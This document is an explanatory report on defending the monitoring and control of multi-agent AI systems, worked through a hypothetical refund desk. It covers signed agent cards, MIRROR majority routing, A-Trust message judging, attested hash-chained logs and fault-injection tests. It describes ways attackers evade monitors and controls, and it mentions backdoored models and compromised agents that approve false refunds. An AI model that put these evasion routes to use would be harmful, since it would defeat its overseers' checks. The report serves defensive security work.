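Signatures in A2A protect the agent card, a public file that lists an agent's skills, address and required credentials. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes an attack in which a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address, so that clients send their work to the attacker. Version 1.0 specifies how to put a card into canonical form, sign it and check it. According to the documentation of AG2, an agent framework, the signature remains valid after the card is stored or passed through a registry, whereas TLS authenticates only a connection.

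But signing a card is optional, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. A valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the card since the key's owner signed it, and Ghumare stresses that the client must decide separately whether to trust that owner. The signature also doesn't cover the messages the agents exchange afterwards, so the refund desk would have to add its own signatures to alerts and approvals.

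Several other A2A rules affect oversight messages:

- An agent must try to deliver each notification at least once, and may deliver it more than once. A duplicate is therefore not proof of an attack, and the recipient has to make sure that a second copy has no effect.
- An agent that obtains a credential during one pause for authorisation must not assume that it covers later messages in the same task. This limits what an attacker can gain by reusing an approval.
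- A request to cancel a task may fail, for example because the agent doesn't support cancellation at that stage. The coordinator should not rely on it as a stop order.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Its specification of 28 July 2026 tightened its login rules. A client that receives a one-time code from a login service must now check the issuer's name, if the reply includes one, before exchanging the code for access. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients from using credentials from one login service with another. Both rules make it harder for a false login service to collect credentials meant for a real one.

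The same version introduced header-based routing, which lets a gateway direct a request by its header without reading the body. Servers reject a request if its header and body disagree, according to *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*. Otherwise, an attacker could label a payment as a harmless lookup to get it past a gateway. The check does not help against a dishonest gateway that changes both the header and the body so that they still match.

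In *ATTP*, Sharif proposes that every message between agents and web servers carry a signature, a timestamp and a nonce (a value used only once), and that every exchange be recorded in a tamper-evident log. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit and which is not a standard.

### One message over several routes

Lun and colleagues propose MIRROR, a defence for agents that communicate through untrusted gateways and have no shared system of keys. The sender sends each message over several routes, which can be different gateways, message brokers, network paths or regions, and the recipient accepts only what a strict majority of them deliver. The number of routes is odd, k = 2t + 1, so t = 2 when there are five routes.

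1. The sender writes the finished message in canonical form, including a sequence number and a timestamp, and computes its digest. MIRROR uses SHA-256, a standard function whose digests are always 32 bytes long.
2. It sends the message and the digest over t + 1 routes, and the digest alone over the other t. With five routes, three carry the full message and two act as witnesses.
3. The recipient counts how many routes report each digest. It accepts one only if more than half of all k routes report it, which means at least three out of five.
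4. It takes the message from any full route whose text matches the winning digest. If no digest has a majority, it rejects the message.

A route that misses the time limit is treated as reporting nothing, but it still counts towards k. Otherwise, an attacker who controls two of the five routes could block two of the three honest ones and win the vote two to one.

Suppose the coordinator orders the registry to cut off the deciding agent, and an attacker who controls two of the routes changes the order to name the paying agent instead. The attacker can compute a correct digest for the false order because the digest function needs no secret key. But the registry receives the false order's digest twice and the genuine one three times, so it accepts the genuine order.

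The proof generalises this example. Let c be the number of routes the attacker controls, with c < k/2. More than half of the routes are then honest and report the digest of the true message, so no other digest can have a majority. The attacker would therefore need a false message with the same digest as the true one, which is infeasible to find with SHA-256. At most t routes are hostile and t + 1 carry the full message, so at least one honest route carries it and the recipient can always recover the true text.

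Lun and colleagues tested MIRROR with five routes on AutoGen programming tasks. The attack never succeeded with one or two hostile routes and always succeeded with three or more. In general, it always fails when fewer than half the routes are hostile and always succeeds otherwise. They say this result follows from the design. The experiment mainly shows that the software does what the proof assumes. With a minority of routes hostile, the attack also never succeeded in Camel, MetaGPT or any of the four ways of connecting the agents.

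MIRROR adds no work for the language models, since the sender writes one message and the recipient reads one. It does add network traffic, because it sends three full copies and two digests instead of one copy. The recipient must also wait for a majority to arrive, and Lun and colleagues did not measure that delay. Privacy gets worse, because the operators of three routes can now read the text.

### Routes that share a provider

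The proof counts hostile routes, but an attacker who takes over a provider controls all of its routes. No single provider, region or administrator may therefore carry a majority of the routes. Five routes through one provider offer no protection against that provider. If the five are split two, two and one among three providers, the message still gets through even if one provider is hostile.

If each provider has an independent 5 per cent chance of compromise in a year, the chance of losing the majority depends heavily on how the routes are divided:

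| Division of five routes | Compromises needed for a majority | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1 | 5% |
| Three providers (2, 2, 1) | 2 | 0.7% |
| Five providers | 3 | 0.1% |

The 2, 2, 1 arrangement is no stronger against compromised providers than three routes with three providers, since any two providers control a majority of the routes in both cases. The extra routes help with ordinary failures, because if all providers are honest, the message still arrives when any two of the five routes fail. With three routes, it arrives only if no more than one fails.

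The recipient can tolerate only a limited number of failed routes, whether the cause is an ordinary fault or an attack. If a hostile provider controls two of the five routes, the other three must all deliver on time. If each of those three misses the time limit for 1 per cent of messages, the recipient rejects about 3 per cent of all messages. If the recipient rejects a stop order, the coordinator would need to notice and send it again.

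Nobody has shown that real routes are independent. In the experiments, all five routes ran as separate requests to one shared system, which counts as a single provider under the paper's rule. Two providers may also rent the same equipment from a third without their customers knowing. Lun and colleagues call measuring route independence the most important open problem.

The software also stops using any route that disagrees with the majority. A slow honest route looks the same as a hostile one that withholds messages, so an attacker who can slow down honest routes might get them removed until the hostile ones are a majority. The proof doesn't depend on this feature, so an operator can leave it out or require a person to confirm each removal.

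MIRROR also assumes both endpoints are honest, so it doesn't protect against a compromised sender or a prompt injection. Lun and colleagues did not test it against signatures, but they acknowledge signatures are stronger because they detect tampering on a single route without needing a majority. The refund desk, with one owner and thirteen members, should use signatures. MIRROR makes more sense for orders to an outside courier's agents if the two companies can't agree on keys.

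### Judging the content of the message

A recipient can also check whether a message looks trustworthy, regardless of its route. Lun and colleagues compared MIRROR with a language model that judged each message. The judge reduced the attack's success rate to between 0 and 0.4 per cent in AutoGen and Camel. It blocked no honest output in AutoGen, but up to 44.2 per cent in Camel. In a separate test on MetaGPT, it used 35 times as many tokens as the unprotected system and stopped only some of the attacks.

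*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests A-Trust, a method that needs less computation. As a language model reads, its attention heads give each word a weight that shows how much the model draws on it at that point. A-Trust uses these weights instead of the model's written output. It averages the weight that each head gives to a message, which produces 32 numbers for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Six simple statistical classifiers then use these numbers to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The researchers trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, in which each untrustworthy message had exactly one of these faults.

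They tested the method on the refusal version of the agent-in-the-middle attack, across four sets of tasks and three ways of connecting the agents:

| Measure | Range |
|---|---|
| Altered messages caught by A-Trust | 79.5–87.1% |
| Altered messages caught by asking a model for a rating | 52.9–67.7% |
| Messages flagged by A-Trust when there was no attack | 6.7–9.6% |
| Attack success without protection | 73.5–94.6% |
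| Attack success with A-Trust | 14.1–24.8% |

These are good results for a method that needs no keys or extra routes. It can also catch some messages from compromised senders, which signatures and MIRROR cannot. But at the refund desk, it would flag between 24 and 35 of the 360 harmless messages an hour, and these false alarms alone would fill or exceed the reviewers' 24 places.

A-Trust would probably also do worse against small changes. A sudden refusal to work is out of place in most conversations, but a payment order changed from $24 to $240 is still clear, relevant and grammatical. A-Trust consults a second model with web search about doubtful facts, but a web search can't show what the deciding agent originally wrote, while a signature check would reveal that the message had been changed.

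A-Trust can also keep a record for each agent. In the experiments, it removed any agent that had more than 80 per cent of its messages flagged over the last 20 tasks. It identified the source of the bad messages every time, removed no agent when there was no attack, and cut the success rate of the agent-in-the-middle attack to at most 2.5 per cent. However, in that attack the agents are honest and the fault is in the link. At the refund desk, an attacker could corrupt the deciding agent's messages until the system removed that agent, leaving the desk without a replacement. The coordinator should check whether the flagged messages carry the agent's valid signature before quarantining it.

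### Logs that show when somebody has changed them

TLS protects a message only while it travels. Once the message is in a log, anyone with write access to the log can alter or delete it. An attacker who has made a false refund has good reason to do so, because investigators and auditors rely on those records. Saltzer and Schroeder's principles include recording compromises, which means that a system that can't prevent a break-in should at least keep a reliable record of it.

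A hash chain makes changes to a log visible. As in the signed task records that Laws and colleagues designed, each record includes the digest of the one before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the digest function, and hᵢ is the digest of record i together with the previous digest. If somebody deletes the third of five records, the fourth still contains the third's digest, but the record before it is now the second, so the digests don't match. Changing the third record also causes a mismatch.

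The last record in the chain is the weak point because no record follows it. If someone deletes the last of five records, the remaining four still form a valid chain. The same is true if they delete several records from the end.

Tallam measured this in the reference implementation of the five-plane architecture. In each of 2,000 trials, the program deleted one record at random from a finished log. The bare chain detected 88.2 per cent of the deletions and missed only deletions at the end of the log. When the system also attested the head of the chain, by separately certifying the latest digest, it detected all 2,000.

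The 88.2 per cent detection rate depends on the length of the logs tested. A bare chain misses a random deletion only when it removes the last of n records, which has probability 1/n, so a miss rate of 11.8 per cent suggests logs of only eight or nine records. The refund desk logs about 8,640 worker messages a day, so a bare chain over one day's log would miss only about one random deletion in 8,640. But attackers don't delete at random, and if they remove the most recent records, a bare chain won't detect it, however long the log is.

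Suppose an attacker breaks into the log at 10:05, just after a false refund, and deletes everything since 10:00. New records then attach to the last one before 10:00, and the chain is valid again. The only trace is a five-minute gap. If the system had attested the chain's latest digest at 10:04, an auditor would find that digest missing from the log.

An attacker who controls the whole log can also change an early record in a bare chain and recalculate every later digest, because the digest function needs no secret. The attested head exposes this change too, since the recalculated chain ends in a different digest.

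The attestation helps only if the attacker can't rewrite it too. The desk should sign it with a key that isn't on the log's machine and store a copy somewhere else. Each attestation should include a sequence number and the time. Otherwise, an attacker could delete the latest one along with the records it covers and present the previous one as current. If the desk makes one attestation every minute, an auditor who finds none for 10:04 knows one is missing.

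Records written since the last attestation, about six worker messages at the desk's normal rate, are still exposed to tampering. The desk could attest more often, or have the payment service wait until an attestation covers the approval. With 20 refunds an hour, the second option would require only 20 extra attestations an hour, and it would prevent an attacker from getting paid and then deleting the approval.

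A hash chain reveals a deletion but can't restore the deleted record, though investigators may still be able to establish limits on what happened. Tallam simulated 1,000 workflows and reconstructed each from only some of its records. The reconstructions never left out an action that had happened, and they never shrank as more records became available. They may include actions that didn't happen, so they give an outer limit on what an agent could have done. At the refund desk, investigators would know from this limit which refunds to check by hand against the payment provider's own records.

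## Which defences cover which attacks?

Most defences cover only some attacks. For example, an attested log would show that somebody had deleted the record of a false refund, but would not have stopped the refund.

In the table, "prevents" means that the attack fails as long as the defence's conditions hold, "detects" means that the operator can find out about the attack, "limits" means that the attack does less damage, and a dash means that the defence does nothing useful. The letter gives the best support for each entry: P for a mathematical proof, E for an experiment, and A for an argument from the design or a calculation. The letter alone doesn't show how strong that support is. Nobody seriously doubts the argument that a digital signature reveals a changed message, for example, while most of the experiments used small test systems.

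| Defence | Flooded monitors | Overloaded reviewers | Compromised worker | Compromised monitor | Compromised coordinator or registry | Altered messages | Altered logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on each sender's messages, work and spending | Limits (E) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | – | – | – | – |
| Triage by risk and a maximum load per reviewer | – | Limits (A) | – | – | – | – | – |
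| Planted cases with known answers | Detects (A) | Detects (A) | – | Detects (A) | Detects (E) | Detects (A) | – |
| Failing closed | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | – | – | – | Limits (A) | – |
| Heartbeats, progress counters and time limits | Detects (A) | Detects (A) | – | – | – | Detects (A) | – |
| Permissions that expire (leases) | – | – | Limits (A) | – | – | Limits (A) | – |
| Attenuation and separation of duties | – | – | Limits (E) | – | – | – | – |
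| Cap on total refunds, enforced by the payment service | Limits (A) | – | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | Limits (A) | – |
| Guards that judge content | – | – | Limits (E) | – | – | Limits (E) | – |
| Signed task record with an audit | – | – | Detects (E) | – | – | Detects (E) | Detects (A) |
| Quarantine | Limits (A) | – | Limits (A) | – | – | Limits (E) | – |
| Quorum of monitors | – | Limits (A) | Limits (E) | Limits (P) | – | Limits (A) | – |
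| Byzantine replication | – | – | – | – | Prevents (P) | – | – |
| Independent check of the registry's records | – | – | – | – | Detects (E) | – | – |
| TLS encryption | – | – | – | – | – | Limits (A) | – |
| Signatures with sequence numbers and expiry times | – | – | – | – | Limits (A) | Detects (A) | Detects (A) |
| Several message routes | – | – | – | – | – | Prevents (P) | – |
| Hash-chained log with an attested head | – | – | – | – | Detects (A) | – | Detects (E) |

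Only two entries are marked "prevents", and both hold only if the attacker controls no more than a limited share of the copies or routes. Of the 44 entries, 30 are supported only by argument. The cap on total refunds covers five of the seven attacks, more than any other defence except planted cases, because it works regardless of which component ordered the payment.

Every entry for overloaded reviewers rests on argument rather than experiment, which fits the research gaps Baek and colleagues found. Only six of the 22 attack studies they examined in detail tested multi-agent systems.

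The table assumes that one company runs all the agents. If a courier runs its own agent, the mail-order company can still limit how many messages it accepts from that agent, but it can't make the courier keep a signed task record. Reid and colleagues point out that the open internet has no central authority to govern the agents.

### Entries that are easy to misjudge

TLS doesn't protect against a compromised worker, because it delivers the attacker's false approval unchanged. Signing the approval doesn't make it true either, but it helps investigators establish who sent it.

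Encryption doesn't stop every replay, because a gateway that holds a genuine approval can send it again over a new connection. In the design that *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes for large companies, each permission is therefore valid only once. If several copies of a component check permissions, they must share a record of the ones already used. Otherwise, an attacker could use the same $240 approval once at each copy of the payment service.

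A coordinator that follows fixed rules is predictable, but it will reach the wrong decision if somebody gives it false information. Goujon's rule is that an agent's statements about itself may make a decision stricter but never more lenient. If the agent deciding on a refund reports that it is unsure, the coordinator can send the case to a reviewer, but if the agent reports that it is confident, the refund should still go through every check.

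A hash chain can reveal later changes to an entry but can't establish that the entry was true when it was written. Goujon considers an agent's recorded reasoning strong evidence about honest errors, but worthless as evidence when an attacker controls the component that writes it. The payment provider's records are more useful in that case, because the attacker would have to compromise another company to change them.

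The proof for a quorum holds only if the operator has correctly estimated how many honest monitors will make the same mistake, so the table entry is "limits" instead of "prevents". A quorum also does not protect against a flood.

The entry for quarantine against altered messages looks better than it is, because the agents removed in the A-Trust experiments were honest.

### Defences that create new openings

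Under a fail-closed rule, an attacker can stop all payments by flooding the monitors. Goujon's design reduces this problem with a "capability envelope", a permission issued in advance for a narrow class of lower-risk actions. Each envelope has a quota and a short expiry, and the component that guards the resource can check it without contacting the rest of the oversight system. The refund desk could use one to enforce its daily $500 limit on unchecked store credit.

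However, the guarding component also needs an up-to-date list of revoked envelopes, and it refuses every request if its list is too old. An attacker could stop the work by blocking updates to the list. Goujon therefore requires the list to be more reliably available than the software that makes the decisions.

Short deadlines can have a similar effect. Goujon's design refuses any request that it hasn't authorised within 500 milliseconds, and aims for 95 per cent of requests to meet that deadline. Taken literally, this target would let a system refuse one legitimate request in twenty, although the same design allows at most 0.5 per cent of legitimate actions to be wrongly refused. An attacker who could add a small delay would cause more refusals.

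Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn of approval systems that fail open, letting an action go ahead if no reviewer answers in time. A request with a two-hour limit, submitted late on a Friday, would go through before anyone looked at it on Monday. Refusing unanswered requests prevents this, but an attacker who fills the reviewers' queue can then get legitimate refunds refused. Passing the request to a second reviewer avoids both problems if one is on duty.

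Quarantining an agent as soon as it is accused lets an attacker remove an honest agent by making it look guilty. Goujon lets either of two named officials tighten a policy immediately, on the grounds that a refusal creates no new security risk. This is reasonable when the danger is theft, but not when a false accusation against the only agent at the desk that can make payments could stop every refund.

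Requiring human approval for the agent's payments is a milder response, but it also carries a risk, because a compromised agent stays connected and can keep misleading the others. The desk should therefore quarantine the agent once it has independent evidence of compromise, such as a warning from a monitor that uses different data.

A circuit breaker, which stops an agent automatically after repeated failures, has the same weakness. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends one that also reacts to repeated refusals by the policy software and hands the case to a person. An attacker could provoke these refusals with a series of malicious emails, which would stop an honest agent and add to the reviewers' work. Counting refusals by customer as well as by agent would help the desk block the source of the emails instead of the agent.

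If the software retires message routes that time out, an attacker can gain a majority by slowing the honest ones. Retired routes should therefore still count towards the total until a person replaces them. Under this rule, if two of five routes are hostile and the software has retired two honest ones, neither a forged stop order nor the genuine one has the majority it needs to get through, and the coordinator notices that no confirmation has arrived.

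Storing decisions for reuse makes checks faster but can delay revoking a permission. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, warn that a control layer can become a bottleneck and suggest reusing authorisations for frequent, low-risk actions. Goujon rules out stored decisions because they delay revocation. But Sharma and Shah's stored authorisations expire and can still be revoked, much like Goujon's envelopes.

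Even the way agents are connected involves a trade-off. Baek and colleagues compare two experiments on different arrangements. Chains were particularly vulnerable to altered messages in one experiment, but in the second they generally leaked less private information than other arrangements. The results don't contradict each other, because the attackers had different powers, but they do mean that no arrangement is safest against every attack.

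Defences can also trigger one another. In an example from Goujon, a filter misclassifies a busy period as an attack and blocks traffic. Other software responds to the drop in traffic by shutting down apparently unneeded machines. When the filter lifts the block, the returning traffic overwhelms the remaining machines. Goujon suggests reversing a recent decision only if the expected improvement meets a set minimum, but has not tested the idea on agents.

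### Three published coverage analyses

Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 sets of published security guidance. They used generative AI to draw up about 1,700 possible threats to multi-agent systems, had a certified specialist review them, and organised the risks into 193 items. They then scored each set of guidance on each item from 1 (minimal guidance) to 3 (a direct and specific remedy), and counted a score of 2 (moderate or indirect guidance) or more as coverage.

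OWASP's guidance for agents covered the most threats, at 65.3 per cent, but it gave a direct and specific remedy for only 14.5 per cent. Its guidance on about half of all the threats was therefore indirect. Guidance from the US defence department's AI office and Narajala and Narayan's framework each covered 62.2 per cent, while the lowest-scoring set of guidance covered 6.2 per cent. On timing and monitoring, the category closest to oversight, the best set averaged only 1.83.

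Five of the items were not covered by any set. One, the exploitation of efficiency measures and resource limits, is closely related to denial of service. Three concern planning methods that many agents don't use. The fifth is a catch-all for other problems of trust between agents, so the lack of specific guidance on it is unsurprising.

Nguyen and colleagues state in their summary that no framework covers a majority of any category. This can't be right, because a framework that covers 65.3 per cent of all items must cover more than half of at least one category. The scores measure what the documents recommend, not whether the recommendations work, and they weight every threat equally.

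Podala Narasimha's analysis covers agents that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. For each of ten threats, it rates seven technical layers and one layer of human governance as a primary defence, a supporting defence or neither. Every threat has at least two defences, including at least one primary defence that operates outside the agent. Impersonation between agents has the least coverage, with the gateway as its only primary defence and the network rules as its only supporting one.

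These marks are Podala Narasimha's own assessment, not measurements. The threat model assumes that the gateway, the policy software, the identity service and Kubernetes' control software are trustworthy. The analysis therefore barely covers a compromised coordinator or registry, though it lists flaws in the policy software as a remaining risk.

Goujon rates six countermeasures against nine threats, also by expert judgement. The six are checking the fingerprints of tool descriptions, isolating untrusted input, encrypting messages between agents, allowing only approved tools, authorising every action, and auditing the agents' recorded reasoning. None is strong against an insider who co-signs a bad policy or against a compromised model provider.

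If a dishonest employee with a signing key approved a rule raising the deciding agent's refund limit from $250 to $5,000, every component would apply it, because the signature is genuine. Goujon proposes an organisational defence in which different people hold the keys and a policy needs two signatures. This protects against one dishonest employee but not against two who cooperate.

A compromised model provider is difficult to defend against because the altered model can propose refunds that look ordinary and stay within every limit. Goujon recommends checking the model's fingerprint and version at the start of each session and regularly running a fixed set of test questions to see whether its behaviour has changed. But a fingerprint helps only if the company knows that the original version was clean, and a model with a back door that responds to a rare trigger could still pass the test questions.

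### The refund desk on a small budget

Suppose the mail-order company can spare one engineer for a few weeks but can't hire anyone or buy new machines. It should first protect the money, since a limit at the payment service works even when the company has misjudged which component an attacker will compromise:

- The payment service caps refunds at $1,500 an hour, accepts only 60-second leases and holds bank transfers when the monitors don't answer. Either reviewer can also pause payments by hand.
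- The paying agent checks every refund against the order database. Agents that read emails have no permission to pay.
- Each worker can send five messages a minute, and each monitor's verdict has a maximum length.
- Alerts, approvals and stop orders carry signatures, sequence numbers and, except for stop orders, expiry times. The log has a hash chain, and the company stores an attestation of its head elsewhere every minute.
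- The reviewers see only the riskiest payments, along with ten planted errors a day. Once a day, the desk also revokes a test agent and checks that nobody can reach it.
- One person drafts each policy change and two others sign it. Goujon requires three separate people for this regardless of the organisation's size, and the refunds manager and the two reviewers are just enough.

This arrangement still has only one coordinator and one registry. The daily test would reveal a registry that ignores all revocations, but not one that ignores them only for a particular agent. One silent monitor would still seriously weaken the vote.

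An attacker who controlled the deciding agent could also steal money within the cap. If the monitors missed the fraud and false refunds replaced all the honest ones, the loss could reach $12,000 in an eight-hour day. But the attacker would need real orders to refund, and customers would probably complain about their missing refunds well before the end of the day.

### The refund desk on a large budget

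With more money, the company could run four copies each of the registry and the coordinator, with different administrators and software. This only works if the coordinator follows fixed rules. The company could also add a second route for stop orders and a spare each for the deciding agent and the paying agent, so that quarantining either agent no longer stops the work.

Two more monitors would bring the total to five, with a quorum of three. Assuming errors are independent and each monitor's error rate stays the same, the desk would let through 12.3 per cent of attacks if one monitor were silent, down from 29.4 per cent. If one monitor flagged everything, the desk would block 6.2 per cent of harmless messages, down from 20.8 per cent. The extra monitors would increase the inspection work by two thirds and would not help against a flood.

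No model provider should supply more than two of the five monitors. If a provider of two were compromised and both monitors stopped flagging attacks, the desk would block something only if all three remaining monitors flagged it, and it would miss 40.7 per cent of attacks. That is a poor result, but if the compromised provider had supplied all five, they might all stop flagging attacks.

Two more reviewers would double the desk's capacity to 48 careful reviews an hour. The desk could then require two approvals for large refunds. Podala Narasimha recommends tying each approval to one exact action and giving it an expiry time, so nobody can use it for a different payment. The reviewers should see the exact amount and recipient, because Nguyen and colleagues warn that a harmless-sounding summary can hide what an action does.

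Such a system is expensive for a desk with thirteen members. Goujon's illustrative budget for a company with 500 software components is €450,222 a year, of which 60 per cent pays for people and only 7 per cent for running the models. In the central scenario, the savings reach Goujon's target of 2.5 times the cost only in systems with at least about 450 components. These figures are assumptions, but they suggest the company should share the replicated services with other departments.

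Even the large budget doesn't stop some attacks. Two dishonest employees can sign a bad policy together, and an attacker can steal customers' data from any copy of the registry. An attacker who submits enough plausible claims can still use up all the reviews, even at 48 an hour instead of 24. Podala Narasimha notes that a policy can forbid known harmful actions but can't ensure that a permitted action is wise. A convincing false claim for $60 may therefore still succeed.

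### Testing the whole system

Testing each defence separately won't reveal conflicts between them. Engineers can look for these conflicts by fault injection, deliberately causing failures and observing how the whole system responds. Sharma and Shah propose causing failures in the registry, policy service, outside providers, network, monitoring data and identity service. They would measure whether and how quickly the system recovers, whether it repeats any actions, and whether its records are complete enough to explain what happened. They have not yet published any results.

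The refund desk could run these tests on a copy of its system with simulated customers and money. Ten faults would cover most of the attacks in the table:

1. One monitor stops answering.
2. All the monitors answer too slowly.
3. One monitor passes everything.
4. One monitor flags everything and fills the reviewers' queue.
5. The deciding agent approves false claims.
6. The coordinator ignores alerts.
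7. The registry confirms a revocation without carrying it out.
8. A stop order never arrives.
9. A payment approval arrives twice.
10. The last five minutes of the log disappear.

Before each test, the engineers should write down what they expect to happen. For example, if a stop order never arrives, the coordinator should detect the missing confirmation and stop renewing the agent's lease, so that payments end within 60 seconds of the last renewal. The engineers should then test the faults in pairs, because real attackers combine them. Slow monitors may be harmless while every worker is honest, but not when the deciding agent is approving false claims.

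Podala Narasimha proposes another test of whether the layers are independent, in which engineers disable the upper layers and see whether the next one stops the attack by itself. At the refund desk, they could switch off the monitors and request a refund for an invented order, which the paying agent's database check should reject. They could then switch off that check and confirm that the payment service still enforces its hourly cap. Without such a test, a working upper layer could hide a broken one beneath it for years.

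A component shouldn't be the only source of evidence about its own performance. Goujon recommends comparing the system's log with records collected where the actions take effect. For the refund desk, this means checking that every payment in the simulated provider's accounts has a matching approval. Goujon also treats a complete absence of refusals as a warning sign, since the check may not be working.

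If an attack fails in all N independent trials, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate under those conditions is below about 3/N. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, they need about 300 trials without a successful attack. Testing ten single faults and 45 pairs of faults to that standard would take 16,500 trials, or nearly four days on one test copy if each trial takes 20 seconds.

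The engineers also need to run ordinary refunds during the tests and count how many the system delays or wrongly refuses, because otherwise a system that blocks everything would get a perfect score. Podala Narasimha suggests measuring how many approvals people must give and how long these take. The desk's reviewers should take part so that the test includes their workload.

These trials use faults the engineers have thought of, whereas an attacker can look for others and change tactics after each failure. Goujon's design therefore includes a quarterly exercise in which a team plays the attacker. The desk should also repeat its own tests whenever it changes a model, a policy or a time limit, because any of these can alter how the defences work together.
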